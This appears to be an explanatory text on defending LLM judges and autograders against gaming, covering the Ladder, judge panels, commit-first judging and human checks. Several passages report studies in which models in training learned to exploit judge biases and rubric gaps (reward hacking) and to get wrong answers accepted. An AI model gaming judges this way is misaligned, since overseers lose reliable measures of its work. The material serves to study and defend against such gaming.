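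In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues penalised careless submissions instead of limiting how many students could make. Students in a software engineering course at the University of British Columbia worked in pairs. When a pair's score dropped from one submission to the next, they permanently lost marks equal to half the drop, although the course forgave their worst drop. The researchers compared 137 pairs under this rule with 163 pairs from the previous term.

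| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

The median hardly moved while the average fell ten points, so a minority of pairs must have done much worse. A third of the students said they tested their own code more, but a fifth mentioned stress, and some stopped at 90% or 95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty. The penalty was not the only change, since the course also dropped a 12-hour wait between grades. The fall in submissions may also be overstated, because the first term's count includes every time students saved code to the shared project. A penalty like this suits a course that wants students to learn to test their own work, but it suits beginners poorly because they may need to see a wrong attempt fail.

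Rounding scores gives people less information per query, but it hides small honest improvements better than it hides large tricks. Delaying rank changes, as in Google's patent, similarly makes it harder for honest website owners to see whether their improvements worked.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning contests, is a more selective limit. With a margin η, it works as follows:

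1. Calculate the new submission's score on the hidden labels, but don't show it.
2. If the score beats the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

The first submission always gets a score. The next table shows an example with a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Actual score | Displayed score |
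|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 72% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 72% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 65.0% | 73% |
| 5 | 73.9% | 73% |

When the displayed score doesn't change, the entrant can't tell whether a submission was much worse or slightly better, and the majority-vote attack depends on that information. If the score changes only when a submission beats the previous best by at least one point, it can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions someone makes.

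Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With k submissions and n labels, the error is at most on the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this bound by only about 13%, while the error that the majority-vote attack can cause on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n), but that limit is lower than this bound, so there may be room for improvement.

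Choosing a margin in advance is hard, so a second version of the Ladder calculates one from the data. It requires a new submission to beat the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. When Blum and Hardt applied it to the 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality contest, only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places.

The guarantee weakens if entrants can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With a fixed number of labels, someone with eight accounts could therefore double the error bound.

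The Ladder also protects only against luck on a particular set of cases. If an LLM judge gives an extra point to any essay with long words, adding them will raise the score by more than the margin, and the Ladder will correctly report that the judge scores the essay higher. The method suits contests and benchmarks with trustworthy hidden labels. It is less useful to a student, who needs to know when a revision has made an essay worse.

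### Changing the judge

A person who learns one judge's weaknesses may gain less if the next query goes to a different judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates LLM judges across the items in a benchmark, which cancels out their average differences in harshness and costs no more per item than using one judge. The study measured the effect on bias but did not test whether rotation reduces gaming.

Rotating judges can confuse an honest writer. Suppose the judges' harshness varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If different judges score two drafts, the difference between the scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points from harshness alone, which would hide most honest improvements. A designer can avoid this by having the same judge score both drafts and changing judges between assignments.

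Yang and colleagues kept one judge but varied its criteria. At each training step, they randomly dropped about 30% or 50% of the rubric, scoring all answers to the same question on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair. With their largest model and science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak by 21.5 points when training used the full rubric and by 16.4 to 18.0 points when criteria were dropped. Varying the criteria slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. The benefit was smaller on medical questions, at one to two points late in training. A teacher who did the same with students would have to tell them the full rubric, or they might ignore a criterion missing from their feedback.

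Panels give every piece of work to several judges. They help most when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

effective judges = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.2, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. In another study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5, and differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

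On one set of questions, Kohli's panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member clearly beat the panel. But Kohli identified the best member from its results on the same questions used for the comparison. An organisation without those results might choose a worse judge, and the average member was right only about 67.5% of the time on the first set, so a panel can still be a reasonable precaution.

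*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) also found that training a model on a plain average of judges' scores worked no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring cases where the judges strongly disagreed worked better. When the case is a student or job applicant, a person would have to settle such disagreements, because the case can't be skipped as it can in training.

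These studies mostly concern ordinary mistakes, and deliberate optimisation makes the problem worse. Zhou trained a small model to get a judge's approval on school maths problems, then gave its wrong answers to a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% afterwards. When Zhou trained a model against the panel itself, a fourth judge that had played no part in the training accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. That judge came from the same family as one member of the panel, so a less similar judge might have accepted fewer.

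Zhou had deliberately prevented the model from reasoning, so about 80% of its answers were wrong. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, its pass rate can't exceed the true success rate by more than the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and got 84% right, the gap between the two rates was only nine percentage points. Panels are therefore riskiest on hard tasks, where many wrong answers might look convincing.

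### Making the judge harder to fool

Using a better judge gives honest people more accurate feedback, so it avoids the main drawback of the previous defences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong judge in training models to answer medical questions. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which a model had just started to get credit. The share of this new credit that three leading models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

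About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several requirements, and the answer met only some of them. A designer could split these criteria, which would also make the feedback clearer. Even a strong judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. After a model was trained with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4% of questions, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

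Some blind spots may never cause trouble. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. Designers can fix the blind spots that people do find by lowering a feature's weight, as in the strategy-robust rules tested in Kenya, or by adding flags like e-rater's.

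### Having the judge answer first

When a task has a correct answer, the judge can solve it before grading, a method known as commit-first judging. The judge writes down its own answer and accepts the submission only if the two match. Without this step, a convincing wrong answer can lead the judge to make the same mistake.

In Zhou's maths experiment, telling the judge to work out the problem again with the submitted answer in view still left it accepting 72% of wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, the figure fell to 1%. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

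share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy.

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found that none of 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used software frameworks used this method. In nine, the judge was told to work through the problem with the submission already in view, the version that had failed in Zhou's test. A shared typing error shows that all nine were copied from one prompt. Developers often modify these defaults, so some finished products may do better.

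Gozel then tested the method on four small programming tasks. A model wrote eight programs at a time, and the search kept the two with the highest scores as the starting point for the next eight, for 96 programs in total. Half of the score came from tests that the search could use and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked. On two of the tasks, the model wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to game. For the other two tasks, the table shows how many programs in each of two runs got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

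| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The faulty programs for the first task merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The ordinary judge gave one of these programs full marks and cited the faulty line as a strength. Commit-first judging solved the problem because the judge's own program was correct.

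On the second task, the judge's own program accepted some invalid durations. Programs with the same fault matched it and got high scores, so the gaming now exploited the judge's mistake instead of its assessment of the submission. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's program did.

Organisations can check for this in advance. Gozel asked each judge to solve every task three times and ran the hidden tests on its answers, which cost about 15 pence for the larger model. That model solved the interval task only once in three attempts, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Under ordinary judging, the smaller model gave high scores to only four faulty programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task. The experiment had too few tasks to show how often commit-first judging backfires. Gozel also has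 a possible conflict of interest, as the founder of a planned company that assesses automated judges. But Zhou found the same limit with other models, where answering first made the smallest judge of computer programs slightly worse and the larger ones better.

Commit-first judging suits maths, code and factual questions that the judge can reliably solve. An honest student could still lose marks for a correct answer that differs from the judge's, and the judge can't explain the mismatch in detail without giving the solution away. For essays, which have no single answer to match, a judge could commit to a list of points that a good essay should make, but Zhou leaves that to future work.

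### Why human checks have to be repeated

Human graders can catch mistakes that LLM judges share, but checking one set of work is a poor guide to how accurate a judge will be on a later set. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of ordinary work and always wrong about work that uses a certain trick. If 1% of people use the trick, the judge is right 97% of the time and looks excellent. If the trick spreads to 30% of people, the figure falls to 69%, although the judge hasn't changed.

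The judge may also change, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends repeating the human check whenever the provider updates the model. Some users reuse a judge for a new purpose without checking it, and *LLJ Cards* (2026) notes that users often assume earlier studies have already validated LLM judges for their task.

A small random sample can miss a new trick. If 2% of submissions use one, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Adding the submissions whose scores have risen most helps, since gaming is more likely there. Some of these scores will have risen through hard work, so a large rise is a reason to read the submission and not evidence of cheating.

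Human graders should decide before they see the machine's score. In experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system, and its mistakes affected their judgments. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* concludes from this work that people who see the machine's assessment first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. If the graders' corrections then go into the judge's prompt as examples, the judge's errors can look like human opinion.

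*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggested labels often adopted them and worked no faster. LLMs appeared to perform significantly better when they were evaluated against those labels. A human check of this kind can therefore take as long as an independent one and make the judge gap look smaller than it is.

Independent grading has its own problems because people find it hard to sum up a long answer in one number, and they tend to change their criteria as they read more examples. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* suggests that people decide which facts a good answer must contain and the model checks for them. This suits factual answers better than personal essays, and a writer could still mention each fact without using it well.

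### A design with separate judges

The following design uses one LLM judge to help people improve and another to assess the result. Suppose a scholarship programme expects 1,000 applicants to write one essay each. All the numbers are invented.

1. The programme publishes its rubric, with one requirement per criterion. Teachers grade 200 old essays without seeing any machine scores, and the programme compares both judges with them.
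2. It tests both judges with padding, repeated text, stock phrases and hidden instructions, and fixes any that produce a lift.
3. The development judge gives each applicant comments and marks on up to five drafts.
4. The final judge, from a different model family and with a different prompt, scores only the last draft. It doesn't see the earlier drafts or their scores, and nobody uses its scores to adjust the development judge.
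5. Teachers grade the first and last drafts of 100 randomly chosen applicants and of the 50 others whose development scores rose most. They read the drafts in random order without knowing which is which. Both judges also score these drafts afresh.
6. The programme decides in advance what it will do if the final judge's gap is too large.

Applicants should choose which draft to submit themselves, rather than leave the choice to the development judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model revised its transcriptions of tables over eight rounds using a judge's feedback. Some versions were better than the original, but the judge could not reliably identify them.

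Suppose the random sample gives these results.

| Assessor | Average rise, first to last draft | Judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Development judge | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Final judge | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Teachers | 0.6 | – |

The teachers' grades rose too, so the feedback helped, although some of the improvement might have happened without it. The final judge's gap is half the development judge's, so the two share some blind spots even though they come from different families. Using only the final judge would have reduced the problem without revealing what remained. The programme estimates the average gap from the random sample alone, because the 50 applicants with the largest rises are not typical, and reads those 50 applicants' essays to find out what they did.

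If the programme had set a limit of 0.3 for the final judge's gap, teachers would now grade the 200 essays the judge ranked highest and choose the winners themselves. They would also read some lower-ranked essays to check whether the judge had left good ones out of the top 200. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends human certification for high-stakes decisions whatever the gap. With two teachers per essay and ten minutes per reading, grading the sample takes 100 hours and grading the top 200 essays takes another 67. Grading every final essay this way would take 333 hours.

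The programme should also keep a measure that doesn't use an LLM judge, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends for studies of AI search. It could track the winners' grades in university writing courses, though these would arrive too late to correct the current year's awards.

Once applicants see their final scores, they and their coaches can start to learn what the final judge rewards. The next year's programme therefore needs a new final judge, and it can use the old one for feedback. Applicants may also get a lower final score than they expected, such as a 4 after a 5 on their last practice attempt. The programme should tell them at the start that practice scores don't count and that a different judge will score the final essay.
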